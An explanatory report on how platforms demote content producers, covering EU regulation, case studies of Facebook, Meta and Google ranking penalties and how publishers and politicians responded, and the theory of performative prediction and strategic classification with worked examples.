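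It is still uncertain how far other users can bring cases like his. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), a summary updated in October, notes that the EU's case law has not settled whether individuals can enforce the Act in court alongside regulators. Dutch courts have enforced it in the meantime. *Dutch court orders Meta to ensure Dutch users' right* (Golunova, 2025) describes a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, in which the Amsterdam court ordered Meta in October 2025 to let Dutch users keep a feed that isn't ranked by an algorithm. The ruling protects viewers' choice of feed but doesn't give producers notice of demotion, though a chronological feed leaves less room for demotion by score.

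The Commission supervises the largest platforms and can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide turnover, while national authorities oversee the rest. It added Reddit to its list in August 2026. Its recent work has mostly concerned effects on viewers. Sarah K (2026), in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, identifies child safety and addictive design as the main themes. In November 2026 the Commission reached a preliminary finding against TikTok. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* concerns a feed that draws people into "rabbit holes", not creators whose videos are secretly demoted.

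On 30 November 2026, the European Commission announced binding commitments from Meta on how Facebook and Instagram users report illegal content and challenge moderation decisions (*Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*). Meta has four months to carry them out. This is the step closest to the interests of demoted producers, but easier appeals will help them little unless they receive notices of demotion that are specific enough to answer.

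The Act could also help researchers measure how demotion changes what people produce. Producers in the EU have a right to be notified of demotion, which similar producers elsewhere may not have. If a platform sends notices only where the law requires them, researchers can compare people like Maya with people like Tom. They would need to check that the platform demotes the same work equally often in both places, and that news of the rule doesn't spread from one group to the other.

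## What publishers and politicians did when their reach was cut

A news site with a social media editor is more likely than Tom, who runs a page of health tips, to work out that a platform has cut its reach. Publishers and politicians have also had their reach cut for years, far longer than the boosts in the experiments lasted. But platforms didn't choose these producers at random, so in every case something other than the demotion may explain what they did next.

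### Clickbait and engagement bait

Facebook designed its rule on clickbait headlines so that publishers could end the penalty by changing their headlines. According to *Further Reducing Clickbait in Feed*, by company researchers Peysakhovich and Hendrix, staff sorted tens of thousands of headlines, counting one as clickbait if it exaggerated the article or withheld information readers needed to understand it. Software then picked out phrases that were common in those headlines and rare in others, much as a spam filter does. Facebook ranked links lower if they came from a page or web domain that kept using such headlines, and said it would stop once a page gave them up.

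Conditions were close to ideal for demotion to work, because the rule was public, headlines were easy to change, and the penalty ended when the behaviour did. But the rule relied on phrases, so a publisher could drop "you'll never believe" and still hold back the point of the story.

On 18 December 2017 Facebook also began to demote engagement bait, and this time there is an estimate of what happened. Chiou and Tucker (2025), in *Algorithms and Online News*, counted visits to 136 news sites from Facebook and from Twitter, which made no similar change, between October 2017 and March 2018. After the demotion, visits from Facebook fell by about 14% relative to visits from Twitter. The estimate is significant only at the 10% level. (The paper also gives the fall as 24%, but that is an arithmetic slip.)

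The loss was concentrated among young sites. By the paper's coefficients, the most recently founded quarter lost about 37% of their Facebook visits relative to Twitter, while the oldest quarter had no measurable loss. Chiou and Tucker suggest that newer sites used more bait because they had fewer loyal readers. But they did not look at the posts, and newer sites could have lost more even if they baited no more than older ones, since a lower score mostly reduces a site's reach among strangers, and newer sites depend more on those readers.

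Chiou and Tucker split the sites by how well they were set up to attract traffic from search engines, which they treat as a measure of internet savvy. Visits to the savvier half dipped in December and returned to their earlier level in January, while the other half showed no similar recovery. Chiou and Tucker think the savvy sites either replaced engagement bait with something that worked equally well or found another way to game the feed.

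Either would count as adaptation, but the evidence for it is indirect, because nobody checked whether the savvy sites' posts had changed. The timing also makes the evidence harder to interpret. The rule was in force for only the last two weeks of December, so January was the first full month under it. A site whose visits were normal in January may have adapted within weeks, or it may have had a poor December for some other reason.

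The average effect is also uncertain because Facebook visits may already have been falling before the rule. Chiou and Tucker tested for an earlier trend by treating November as the date of the change, and found nothing significant. But the test used only two months of data, and its estimate was a fall of about 20% between October and November, which is larger than the effect they attribute to the rule. That fall was not noticeably steeper for newer sites, so the finding about them is more secure than the average.

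A second change, in January 2018, favoured posts from friends and family, which pushed publishers' posts down. Publishers feared this change far more, and one, LittleThings, cited it when it closed. Chiou and Tucker found no measurable effect on visits from Facebook, although their margin of error ranges from a fall of about 19% to a rise of about 14%. Their estimate is also an average over 136 sites, which can hide the closure of one.

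### Repeat sharers of false stories

A Facebook employee told a journalist that an account became a repeat offender if it received two strikes for spreading false stories within 90 days, and Facebook could then reduce the distribution of everything the account posted. The rule first covered pages and websites, and Facebook began enforcing it widely against groups in February 2021.

*Measuring the effect of Facebook's downranking interventions against groups and websites* (Vincent, Théro and Shabayek, 2022) uses engagement (likes, comments and shares) to estimate the size of the cut, because the researchers had no view counts.

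| Producers | How the researchers identified the penalty | Median change in engagement per post or article |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | An administrator posted Facebook's notice | −16% |
| 138 groups | Two or more links rated false within 90 days | −31% |
| 275 websites | Two or more widely shared articles rated false within 90 days | −41% |
| 168 websites | The same rule, with a second list of fact-checks | −47% |

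The researchers did not have Facebook's full list of strikes, so they could only guess when a penalty was in force, which probably makes their estimates too small. An earlier study by two of them is some evidence that the penalty caused the drop. In 2019 and 2020, when the rule covered pages but not groups, pages lost about half their engagement per post after a second false story, while groups lost none.

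To see how producers responded, Vincent and colleagues looked at 81 groups whose administrators had posted the notice and so certainly knew about it. The median group had 14.4 posts a day in the 30 days before the notice and 11.9 in the 30 days after. With so few groups, this 17% drop falls short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.08). Among posts with links, the median share that pointed to low-credibility websites was 10% both before and after.

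So a group could know about the penalty and the reason for it and still carry on much as before. This may be because the notice went to the group's administrators, while many people write its posts, a problem Reddit's quarantine also had. The sample may have missed groups that changed without complaining, because it consisted of groups that had complained in public. The measure would also miss a group that stopped linking to false stories and posted screenshots of them instead.

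Facebook also made strikes easy to remove. Its notice to administrators read, "You can delete false information to help restore your group's distribution." Deleting a post cancelled the strike, and a website could have its strike lifted by adding a correction. This rewarded deleting or correcting a story after a fact-check, when most of its audience had probably already seen it. A group could clear its strikes without sharing fewer false stories, by deleting each one once a fact-checker found it. Vincent and colleagues proposed counting a deleted post as half a strike and judging accounts over longer periods.

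The groups' total engagement showed no downward trend during 2021. The websites' total fell from mid-2020, but so did their engagement on Twitter, which had no partnership with fact-checkers. The researchers therefore don't attribute the fall to Facebook's penalty.

On 7 January 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced that the company would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, stop demoting posts there that fact-checkers had rated false, and rely on notes written by users. Meta still demotes such posts in other countries. Kaplan also announced the end of a much broader demotion, which had covered news and politics for nearly four years.

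### News on Facebook, 2021 to 2024

In February 2021, Meta began testing ways to show people less political content, initially in the United States, Canada, Brazil and Indonesia. Its main method was to give less weight to predicted comments and shares when ranking political posts. The company expanded the tests over the next year and applied the policy worldwide in July 2022. In April 2023 it made further changes, including one that kept several political posts from appearing in a row.

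*Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (Talaga, Wertz and colleagues, 2025) tracked 40 American news organisations from January 2016 to February 2025, covering 5.2 million posts and 7.9 billion reactions, along with 21 large non-news pages such as those of Walmart, Netflix and the NFL. Reactions per news post fell by about 78%, from roughly 2,400 in the year before the policy to about 520 in the second half of 2023 and early 2024. Reactions to the non-news pages rose by 78% over the same period.

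The starting point makes the policy's effect look slightly larger, because the year before the policy included a presidential election and the first months of the pandemic, when people reacted to news more than usual. Measured from the period before that, which averaged about 1,550 reactions per post, the fall is two thirds. The comparison with Walmart and the NFL also exaggerates the difference between news pages and other pages, because other posts took the space that news lost in the feed.

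Talaga and colleagues examined the other explanations. Facebook did not lose American users, and the share of Americans who used it for news rose from 28% to 32%. News sharing did not fall in the same way on other platforms. Before the policy, they detected no difference between the trends for news and non-news pages, so the later divergence is hard to attribute to a general loss of interest in Facebook.

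After losing most of their audience's reactions, the outlets posted on Facebook as much as before or more, though they did not flood it with posts. From week to week, how much they posted was almost unrelated to how many reactions they got (correlations of about 0.09).

News organisations can care about reach and still keep posting news after a demotion. The policy demoted news as a subject, so an outlet could escape it only by ceasing to cover news, whereas a publisher demoted for clickbait can stop using it. Posting a link to an existing article also takes almost no effort, so an outlet has little reason to stop even when few people see it. For the outlets whose website traffic the researchers could check, monthly visitors stayed fairly stable, which suggests that the lost reach did not threaten the business.

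The study counted posts but did not examine their content. An editor could have replaced political stories with health features, or moved reporters to newsletters, without changing the number of Facebook posts.

Demotion did change which news got attention. Outlets that several independent organisations rated as low-quality averaged 2,924 reactions per post over the whole period, against 915 for high-quality ones, but the groups converged on similar low levels while the policy was in force. When reactions to news recovered, from 633 to 1,193 per post, the gains went to the low- and medium-quality outlets. The low-quality outlets seem to have waited for the policy to end rather than improved their work, since improvement would be expected to keep the old gap closed.

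That recovery is less certain than the fall. The best estimate for when it began is 9 December 2024, a month before Kaplan's announcement, though the margin of error just includes the date of the announcement. The data end in mid-February 2025, a few weeks into a new presidency, when low-quality outlets tend to do well anyway.

Meta has kept its new approach to political posts. In *Our Approach to Political Content*, updated in September 2025, it says it will treat them more like other posts and use its predictions about each person to decide who sees them.

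### Politicians and extremists in Italy

The same policy reached Italy, where it produced the most quoted example of demotion backfiring. Giglietto (2026), in *A Pretty Blunt Approach*, a working paper named after Kaplan's verdict on the policy, used data that Meta provides to approved researchers. It covers 2.5 million Facebook posts from 901 accounts between January 2021 and November 2025. The accounts fall into four groups:

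- 281 members of parliament who won seats in both 2018 and 2022
- 272 who won seats only in 2022
- 202 widely followed politicians outside parliament
- 146 pages and public figures that Giglietto calls extremist

The last label is broad. These pages mostly attack institutions, the mainstream media and Covid vaccines, from the far left as well as the right, and also post news commentary and lifestyle content. Giglietto took the list from other researchers.

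Meta never announced a start date for Italy, so Giglietto estimated one from the data. He used two statistical methods to find abrupt changes in the re-elected members' views, reactions, shares and comments, and kept the dates that both methods identified. Reach dropped in September 2021, ten months before Meta's worldwide announcement, and again in January 2023. It partly recovered in March 2025, two months after the reversal. The re-elected members' views per post fell from 53,368 to 26,079 and then to 14,869, a total drop of 72%, before rising to 34,918.

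| Change in views per post since early 2021 | Sept 2021 to Dec 2022 | Jan 2023 to early March 2025 | After early March 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-elected members | −51% | −72% | −35% |
| New members | −36% | −51% | +48% |
| Politicians outside parliament | −42% | −57% | −31% |
| Extremist accounts | −4% | −24% | −26% |

| Change in posts per week since early 2021 | Sept 2021 to Dec 2022 | Jan 2023 to early March 2025 | After early March 2025 |
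|---|---|---|---|
| Re-elected members | −6% | −26% | −28% |
| New members | 0% | +5% | +18% |
| Politicians outside parliament | −15% | −41% | −43% |
| Extremist accounts | −2% | +62% | +141% |

The policy probably caused much of the fall in reach, though perhaps not all of it, since the drop and the recovery both fit what Meta announced. Giglietto had no comparison pages outside politics. The view counts also include paid views, so a politician who stopped buying advertising would also seem to lose reach. The second drop came just after an election season, when interest in politics would have cooled anyway. Giglietto leans toward thinking that Meta suspended the policy for the election and then restored it, but says he can't be sure.

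The extremist accounts' total weekly views rose from 43.4 million in early 2021 to 49.3 million between January 2023 and March 2025, although each post reached fewer people. In his discussion, Giglietto interprets this as adaptation, with the accounts posting more to make up for lower reach, but in his results section he leaves the cause open.

The first two periods fit the idea of compensation well. Until the end of 2022, the extremist accounts had lost hardly any reach per post and posted about as much as before. In January 2023, their reach per post fell by about a fifth and their posting rose by more than half.

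The accounts' later behavior fits poorly with the idea that they posted more to make up for lost reach. After March 2025 their reach per post stayed the same, yet they increased their posting by another 49%. Long before then, they were already posting more than they needed to recover their old total reach. Reach per post had fallen 24%, which takes about 32% more posts to offset, and they were posting 62% more. Someone who simply wants as many views as possible has a reason to post more whether or not a platform demotes them.

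It is possible that the cut taught these accounts that volume works, and that they kept at it once they knew. But at least three other explanations would produce the same figures:

1. The paper reports posts for each group as a whole. If some of the 146 accounts opened or became active only in 2023 or later, the total would grow without any account posting more. A list of prominent accounts drawn up late in the period would tend to contain exactly such accounts.
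2. The cause may run the other way. An account that posts twice as often to the same followers will usually get fewer views for each post, so the rise in posting may explain part of the fall in reach.
3. The accounts may have grown for unrelated reasons, such as more money, more staff or software that makes posts quicker to produce.

Mainstream politicians, by contrast, lost much more reach, and most of them posted less. Discouragement could explain the drop, but the re-elected members' posting did not recover when their reach more than doubled after the reversal. Perhaps their staff had moved to other platforms by then and had no reason to come back. Some of the politicians outside parliament were former members, who had less to post about after losing their seats. The new members posted slightly more after losing half their reach, but they had also just been elected.

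So none of the four groups both posted less when its reach fell and posted more when its reach rose. Researchers could settle some of this by counting each account's posts and leaving out accounts that weren't active in 2021. Giglietto has published his code, and researchers with access to Meta's data can use the same lists of accounts.

It is also unclear why the extremist accounts lost so little reach per post. They averaged only 12,529 views per post to begin with, which may mean that Facebook was already demoting some of them for sharing false stories. A classifier designed to detect posts about elections and legislation might also miss a post about vaccines or an insult aimed at a newsreader.

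### Publishers who rented out their search rank

Google ranks a page partly by the reputation of the site that hosts it. A coupon company that would struggle to rank by itself can therefore pay a national newspaper to host its pages, which then rank higher because of the newspaper's reputation. People in the search business call this parasite SEO (search engine optimisation).

Google announced a policy against it in March 2024, began enforcing the policy that May and widened it in November. When a reviewer finds that a section of a site breaks the rule, Google applies a "manual action", which lowers only that section in search results. The site's owner gets a notice and can ask for a second review. Google has published no figure for the average loss, but Stanciuc (2026) says in *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* that a manual action could take a section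 out of search almost overnight.

Search consultants told Press Gazette that the November actions hit sections including Forbes Advisor, CNN Underscored and the *Wall Street Journal*'s Buy Side, days before the Black Friday sales. Google had tried to anticipate how publishers would respond. Its *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024) warned that moving a penalised section to another address on the same domain would not solve the problem and might bring a wider penalty. Owners who hid the section from search still had to write to Google and explain before the manual action could be lifted.

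The clearest reported change in how a publisher worked was at Forbes, where an editor told writers that the product review section, Forbes Vetted, would stop hiring freelancers, citing Google's policy. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Forbes Fires Freelancers Over Google's Site Reputation Abuse Policy*, Google's spokesperson replied that using freelancers does not break the rule unless the content is also designed to exploit the site's ranking. Forbes may have misread the rule, or decided it was safer to drop anything a Google reviewer might take for outside content. Either way, the freelancers lost work, and nothing suggests that the reviews got better.

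It is hard to tell how much traffic publishers lost because of the policy, since several of the same sections had already lost visibility in September and October 2024. PPC Land reported that those earlier losses looked automatic, that Google denied any connection with the policy, and that shopping results, AI summaries and Reddit threads were replacing publishers' pages. A publisher that closed its review section that winter might have done so even without a penalty.

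European publishers could also try to get Google's anti-spam policy changed. After complaints from the German media company ActMeraki and from publishers' groups, the European Commission opened an investigation on 13 November 2025. The Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest platforms, requires Google to treat publishers fairly and without discrimination. According to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google's anti-spam policy* (2025), the Commission thought the policy appeared to affect a common and legitimate way for publishers to earn money. Google called the investigation misguided, but it could face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover for a breach, and in May 2026 it offered concessions](The Next Web).

 

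The Next Web (2026) reported that Google was willing to adjust how it applied the policy to news sites and to make the effect on publishers' pages more transparent.

Under Google's *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), manual actions have had no effect since 30 August on results shown to people searching in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). They still apply everywhere else, so the same coupon page can rank well in Berlin and badly in Boston. In the European Economic Area, Google may instead separate a section from its host site, so that over time the section ranks on its own.

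In *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, Rijo (2026) describes a penalty as intervening against a ranking and separation as withdrawing a subsidy. Suppose a coupon page would score 40 by itself and the newspaper's reputation adds 30. A penalty that halves the total leaves the page with 35, less than it would score on its own site, so the coupon company has a reason to leave. Separation removes only the newspaper's 30 and leaves the page with 40, so renting the space neither helps nor hurts its score.

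Separation also reduces a section's reach through its ranking score instead of a visible penalty. Leerssen feared companies would make this change to avoid disclosure, though here Google made it under pressure from a regulator. According to the help page quoted in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Won't Enforce Its Site Reputation Policy Manual Actions In Europe* (2026), separation isn't automatic for sections that Google had already penalised, and a separated section doesn't immediately lose the host's ranking signals.

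Reuters' *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine* (2026) reports that the Commission's spokesman welcomed "the repeal of this policy" and said the Commission would monitor what replaced it. The Commission had aimed to finish the investigation within twelve months. That period ended in November 2026, apparently without a formal decision.

Politicians can also try to change the platforms' rules. In Italy, members of the governing Brothers of Italy and the opposition Democratic Party are the first signatories of a proposal for rules on transparency and equal treatment of political content on social platforms, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. Few of the pole dancers and hobbyists who complain about shadow banning have that kind of influence.

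### Adaptation, selection or only lost reach

Only two of the five cases show signs of adaptation. Forbes changed who wrote its reviews, and the savvier news sites may have changed their posts after Facebook demoted engagement bait. Both rules targeted a practice that publishers could drop without giving up their business. Neither case shows that the work improved, and the only evidence for the second is visit counts.

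The penalised Facebook groups and the American news outlets mostly just lost reach. The groups knew what they had done wrong but could clear a strike by deleting a post, and the outlets had nothing to correct.

Selection is easiest to measure in Italy, where it worked against anything Meta could have wanted. The extremist accounts' share of the four groups' combined views rose from 12% in early 2021 to 36% between January 2023 and March 2025. Selection accounts for the rise to about 21%, which is the share the uneven cuts in reach per post would have produced if every group had kept posting at its old rate.

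The other 15 percentage points came from mainstream politicians posting less and extremist accounts posting more. Some of that may be adaptation, and some may be accounts starting or stopping altogether. All of it could have happened without any account changing the kind of thing it posts.

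## Predictions that change what they predict

Giglietto found three abrupt changes in the reach of Italian politicians over five years. Platforms update their classifiers much more often than that, and they train each new version on posts that producers wrote under the previous one. Facebook's clickbait rule, for example, relied on certain phrases. Once publishers drop "you'll never believe", the phrase no longer helps identify clickbait. If Facebook retrains its classifier on the new headlines, the classifier will give the phrase less weight, and publishers can start using it again.

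Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when a loop like this settles down. They call a prediction performative if making it changes the thing it predicts. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, point out that this change can make the prediction come true or make it wrong. A video may become popular because a platform predicted that it would and showed it to more people, while a forecast of light traffic may turn out wrong because it draws drivers onto the road. A platform that demotes clickbait hopes that acting on its prediction will similarly make it less true.

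The problem is older than machine learning. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that any forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so make itself wrong. In 1954 Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that if people respond to forecasts without sudden jumps, at least one forecast will come true after publication. On a square graph with the prediction along the bottom and the outcome it causes up the side, any unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge has to touch the diagonal, where prediction and outcome are equal. A line with a gap can miss the diagonal, and such gaps also cause problems for classifiers.

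### The classifier and the posts that follow it

Write θ for a classifier's settings, such as the weight it gives each phrase. In ordinary machine learning, the posts it has to judge come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues replace this with a map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of posts the platform will see once it deploys θ. If ℓ(z; θ) is the loss, meaning how badly the classifier handles a post z, then the performative risk is

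PR(θ) = the average of ℓ(z; θ) over posts z drawn from D(θ)

θ appears twice because a new classifier changes both how the platform treats posts and which posts people write. The performative optimum is the θ with the lowest performative risk. A stable point is a θ that has the lowest average loss on the posts in its own D(θ), so a platform that retrains on those posts gets the same classifier back. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers. Nothing in the data gives the platform a reason to change its classifier, but another classifier, facing the different posts it would bring about, might do better.

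The map covers any reason the posts change, including adaptation, selection and disguise. *Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) studies selection alone. In its model, the groups of people never change, but their shares of the population do, depending on how accurate the classifier is for each group.

### Choosing a penalty when producers react

Suppose a platform has one setting to choose, the share t of reach that it takes away from posts that break a rule. With no penalty, producers make one unit of violations. As the penalty rises they make fewer:

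z = 1 − 0.5t

Even if the platform removes all the reach, half of the violations remain. The penalty also hits some innocent posts, and the platform puts this collateral cost at t²/2. Viewers still see z(1 − t) of the violations, so the total loss is

z(1 − t) + t²/2

A team that retrains in the ordinary way measures violations z, treats z as fixed, and picks the best penalty t for it. Raising t a little prevents harm at a rate of z and adds collateral damage at a rate of t, so the best choice is t = z. If the team starts with no penalty, it sees z = 1 and sets t = 1. Violations fall to 0.5, so it lowers the penalty to 0.5. Violations then rise to 0.75, so it raises the penalty to 0.75. The next penalties are 0.625 and 0.688, and they eventually settle at the stable point of 0.667, where z is also 0.667.

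Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining always settles like this if three conditions hold:

- The population's sensitivity, ε, limits how far the posts move when the classifier changes. They measure the distance between two batches of posts by the least total shifting it would take to turn one into the other. If the settings change by 0.1, the batch may move by at most 0.1ε.
- The loss is smooth, with constant β. A small change in the posts then makes only a small change in the slope of the loss, which determines where the best setting lies.
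- The loss is strongly convex, with constant γ. It curves upward like a bowl, at least as steeply as γ requires, so there is one best setting and a slight tilt moves it only slightly.

If the settings change by some amount Δ, the posts move by at most εΔ. That changes the slope of the loss by at most βεΔ, and the best setting moves by at most βεΔ/γ. When

ε < γ/β

each retraining changes the classifier less than the one before, and the process converges on a single stable point. Each retraining leaves at most εβ/γ of the remaining distance. In the example β and γ are both 1 and ε is 0.5, so every retraining halves the distance to 0.667.

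In the same example, the penalty may never settle if any one condition fails. If producers react twice as strongly, so that z = 1 − t, a team that starts with no penalty alternates between penalties of 0 and 1 forever. If the collateral cost is a straight line, 0.7t, the loss has no curvature and the best penalty is always all or nothing. The team removes all reach when z is 1, sees z fall to 0.5, and drops the penalty, which sends z back to 1. If managers count harm double whenever violations exceed 0.7, the slope of the loss jumps there and the penalty alternates between 1 and 0.5, although 0.667 is still a stable point.

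Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail if any one of the conditions is missing. They tested the theory on simulated loan applicants whose features came from real credit data but whose reactions came from a formula, so the test could not show how strongly real people react.

A stable point can also be a bad outcome. Perdomo and colleagues prove that a stable point lies within 2Lε/γ of the performative optimum, where L limits how fast the loss changes as the posts change. In the example this distance is 1, the whole range of possible penalties, so the guarantee is useless even though the actual gap is small.

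*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that the only stable point can have the highest performative risk of all. Suppose a platform sets its feed at θ, somewhere between −1 (all sport) and 1 (all politics), and producers follow it three quarters of the way, so that what they make is z = 0.75θ. Let the loss be θ²/2 − θz, which penalises a lopsided feed but rewards one that matches what producers make. Retraining sets θ equal to the current z, so the feed moves a quarter of the way back to the middle each time and ends at 0. Once producers have responded, the platform's loss is highest at this balanced feed, where it is 0, and lowest at either extreme, where it is −0.25. A viewer might well prefer the balanced feed, but the example shows that a classifier can stop changing under retraining without being the best one by the platform's own measure.

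### Counting the response with the wrong objective

A team that knows how producers react can put the response into the loss:

(1 − 0.5t)(1 − t) + t²/2 = 1 − 1.5t + t²

This loss is lowest at t = 0.75, a slightly heavier penalty than retraining finds. If violations stayed as they are at the stable point, moving to 0.75 would raise the loss from 0.444 to 0.448. But violations fall in response to the heavier penalty, which brings the loss down to 0.4375. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this way of lowering the loss steering, as opposed to learning.

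Now suppose the team's managers care about how much harm it suppresses. The team then maximises

zt − t²/2 = t − t²

The best penalty is now 0.5, lighter than the one the team would have reached by ignoring the response altogether.

| Penalty t | Violations z | Harm viewers see | Harm suppressed | Collateral cost | Harm seen plus cost | Harm suppressed minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.125 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
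| 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.222 | 0.444 | 0.222 | 0.444 | 0.222 |
| 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.156 | 0.469 | 0.281 | 0.4375 | 0.1875 |

A team that maximizes harm suppressed minus cost gains by deterring fewer people, even if nobody intends that, because a lighter penalty leaves more violations to suppress. The alternative is to minimize harm seen plus cost, which equals z minus (harm suppressed minus cost), where z is total harm, both seen and suppressed. A team that treats z as fixed gets the same answer from both objectives. The choice matters only when the team learns to anticipate how people respond to the penalty. If the team is maximizing harm suppressed minus cost, anticipating that response makes the result worse for viewers.

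It isn't always clear which objective is wrong. The first one assumes that violations missing from the data are gone from the platform. If producers have instead disguised them so that the classifier misses them, they reach viewers in full and the total stays at 1. Viewers then see 1 − zt, and the penalty that minimises harm seen plus cost is 0.5. If half of the missing violations are gone and half are disguised, that penalty is 0.625. An ordinary retraining team ends at 0.667 in every case, because it measures only what the classifier catches. To do better, the team has to know what share of the missing violations are really gone, which it can't learn from the classifier's counts.

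### Paying to look better

Before the term "performative prediction" existed, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, studied one reason the data can change, that people spend money or effort to alter their own features. Their example is a school that admits children partly by the number of books at home, because that number correlates with success at school. Parents who know this can buy books that no one reads.

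They describe a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a classifier that accepts (+1) or rejects (−1) each person. The Contestant sees the classifier and may change a person's features, at a cost. Going from rejected to accepted is worth 2, so the Contestant makes the lowest-cost change that gets the person accepted, provided it costs less than 2. The Jury's payoff is how often its verdict matches the one the person's original features deserved. Because the Jury moves first, its best strategy is to allow for these changes in advance. The pass mark of 2 in the earlier example was such a strategy, since every producer could add up to 2 points to their score cosmetically.

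Perdomo and colleagues show that the Jury's best strategy is a performative optimum. The map D(θ) replaces each person's features with their best response to θ and keeps the original label.

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. Some changes to a message hurt the spammer more than others. Removing a link to malware, for instance, defeats the message's purpose. The researchers' classifier beat a standard one even when they somewhat misjudged how much each change would hurt the spammer and there was little gaming.

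The model assumes that people never change the outcome they deserve by changing their features. *Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (2026) drops this assumption, so the same effort can raise both a person's score and their real quality, as in Kleinberg and Raghavan's restaurant example.

Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Filtering for Content Moderation*, apply the game to people who exaggerate their posts to join a harmful trend. Exaggeration brings attention, but the post no longer expresses what its author meant. Suppose posts lie on a line from mild to extreme, and each unit a post moves toward the extreme gains its author one unit of attention. The author's net benefit is that attention minus the square of the post's distance from the author's natural position. Without moderation, everybody moves half a unit toward the extreme.

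Now the platform blocks everything beyond 0.5. Someone whose natural position is 0.2 would have posted at 0.7 but now posts at 0.5. Someone whose natural position is 0.6 also posts at 0.5. Someone at 1.5 would have to moderate their post so much that they prefer to be blocked. The filter reduces exaggeration most when its cutoff falls where people's positions are most concentrated, but a cutoff there would also block many people. Ahmadi and colleagues treat the choice of filter as a trade-off between distortion and free speech, and prove that finding the best one is computationally hard even for simple linear rules.

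If the platform demotes posts instead of blocking them, and so takes back a share k of the attention that exaggeration brings, everybody moves (1 − k)/2 toward the extreme. With k at one half, the person at 0.2 posts at 0.45 and the person at 0.6 posts at 0.85. With k at 1, as in Zuckerberg's proposal for borderline content, nobody exaggerates. Posts also don't crowd at the limit, and what people post changes gradually with k, as the theorem on retraining requires. But the person at 1.5 now stays on the platform, and the calculation assumes that the platform can measure exaggeration accurately.

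### Producers who never respond

In *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification*, Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) studied a hard pass mark on a single feature when some people game it perfectly and a random share of the population never changes anything. No stable point exists unless that share is zero or the whole population.

The earlier example with a pass mark of 2, in which everyone at 0 or above deserves full reach, shows why. Suppose 5% of producers never adjust their scores. The deserving ones among them who score below 2 fail, and they make up 2.4% of all producers. The platform retrains to fix this. In its data, the undeserving all score below 0, because they couldn't reach 2 and so didn't try to climb. A mark of 0 would classify everyone in the data correctly, so the platform adopts it. Undeserving producers who start between −2 and 0 then climb to 0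 and pass, and they make up 45% of all producers.

The next retraining puts the mark just above that crowd. The crowd moves up to meet it, and the mark rises gradually until it is close to 1. By then nearly half of the crowd deserves to pass, so letting everyone in gives the platform a lower loss than shutting everyone out. The mark drops back to 0 and the cycle starts again. If everyone had responded to the mark, the platform could have kept it at 2.

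How much this matters depends on whether real people cluster at cutoffs. Jagadeesan and colleagues found little sign that they do. American credit scores from 2003 showed no jump at 620, a common cutoff for good loan rates, and Yelp restaurant ratings showed no significant jump at the points where the site rounds them up. Scores on New York's high school exit exams did jump at the pass mark, but only while teachers graded their own students and could nudge them over it. In the field experiment in Kenya, people who had seen the exact rule tended to change in the right direction, though with a lot of variation, and people who hadn't seen it often changed in the wrong direction.

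Facebook commenters didn't bunch below the cutoffs for hiding and deletion either, though they couldn't see their scores. *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification* (Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh, 2024) reports user studies in which people misjudged how much each feature counted, and shows that such mistakes can help or hurt the firm using the classifier.

Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a model in which each person responds to a slightly wrong version of the rule. The population's response is then smooth, and a stable point exists even if some people never respond. The best pass mark is also lower than it would be if everyone gamed the rule perfectly. A platform that assumes perfect gaming will therefore set its mark too high, and deserving people will have to do more to reach it. This is a reason to prefer graded demotion penalties, like Meta's, which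 depend on how confident the classifier is. The model also suggests that the pole dancers guessing at Instagram's rules may be making its classifiers easier to keep stable, to their own detriment.

If producers respond gradually, those who never respond make retraining safer. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, let a share α of the data ignore the classifier and drift for outside reasons. The condition for retraining to work becomes

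ε < γ/((1 − α)β)

If half of the data comes from people who ignore the classifier, the platform can handle twice as strong a response from everyone else and still reach a stable point. But that point then moves with outside events. Suppose half of the violations in the penalty example come from people who ignore the penalty, and that these people post at their full rate during an election and at 60% of that rate otherwise. The stable penalty is then 0.8 in election season and 0.64 the rest of the time. Each retraining closes three quarters of the gap, which is fast enough to keep up with elections but not with a subject that changes every week.

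Producers may hardly respond. In the boost experiments, 1% more attention raised output by about 0.02% at most. If the response in the example is s instead of 0.5, so that z = 1 − st, the stable penalty is 1/(1 + s). The penalty that minimises harm seen plus cost is (1 + s)/(1 + 2s), and the penalty that maximises harm suppressed minus cost is 1/(1 + 2s).

| Strength of response s | Stable point | Least harm seen plus cost | Most harm suppressed minus cost |
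|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.50, though retraining never gets there | 0.67 | 0.33 |

At 0.02, a platform could ignore this theory and lose almost nothing. That number comes from boosts and counts posts of every kind, so it's a weak guide to how violators would react to demotion. But a platform would need a number like this before deciding that performative effects are worth modelling.

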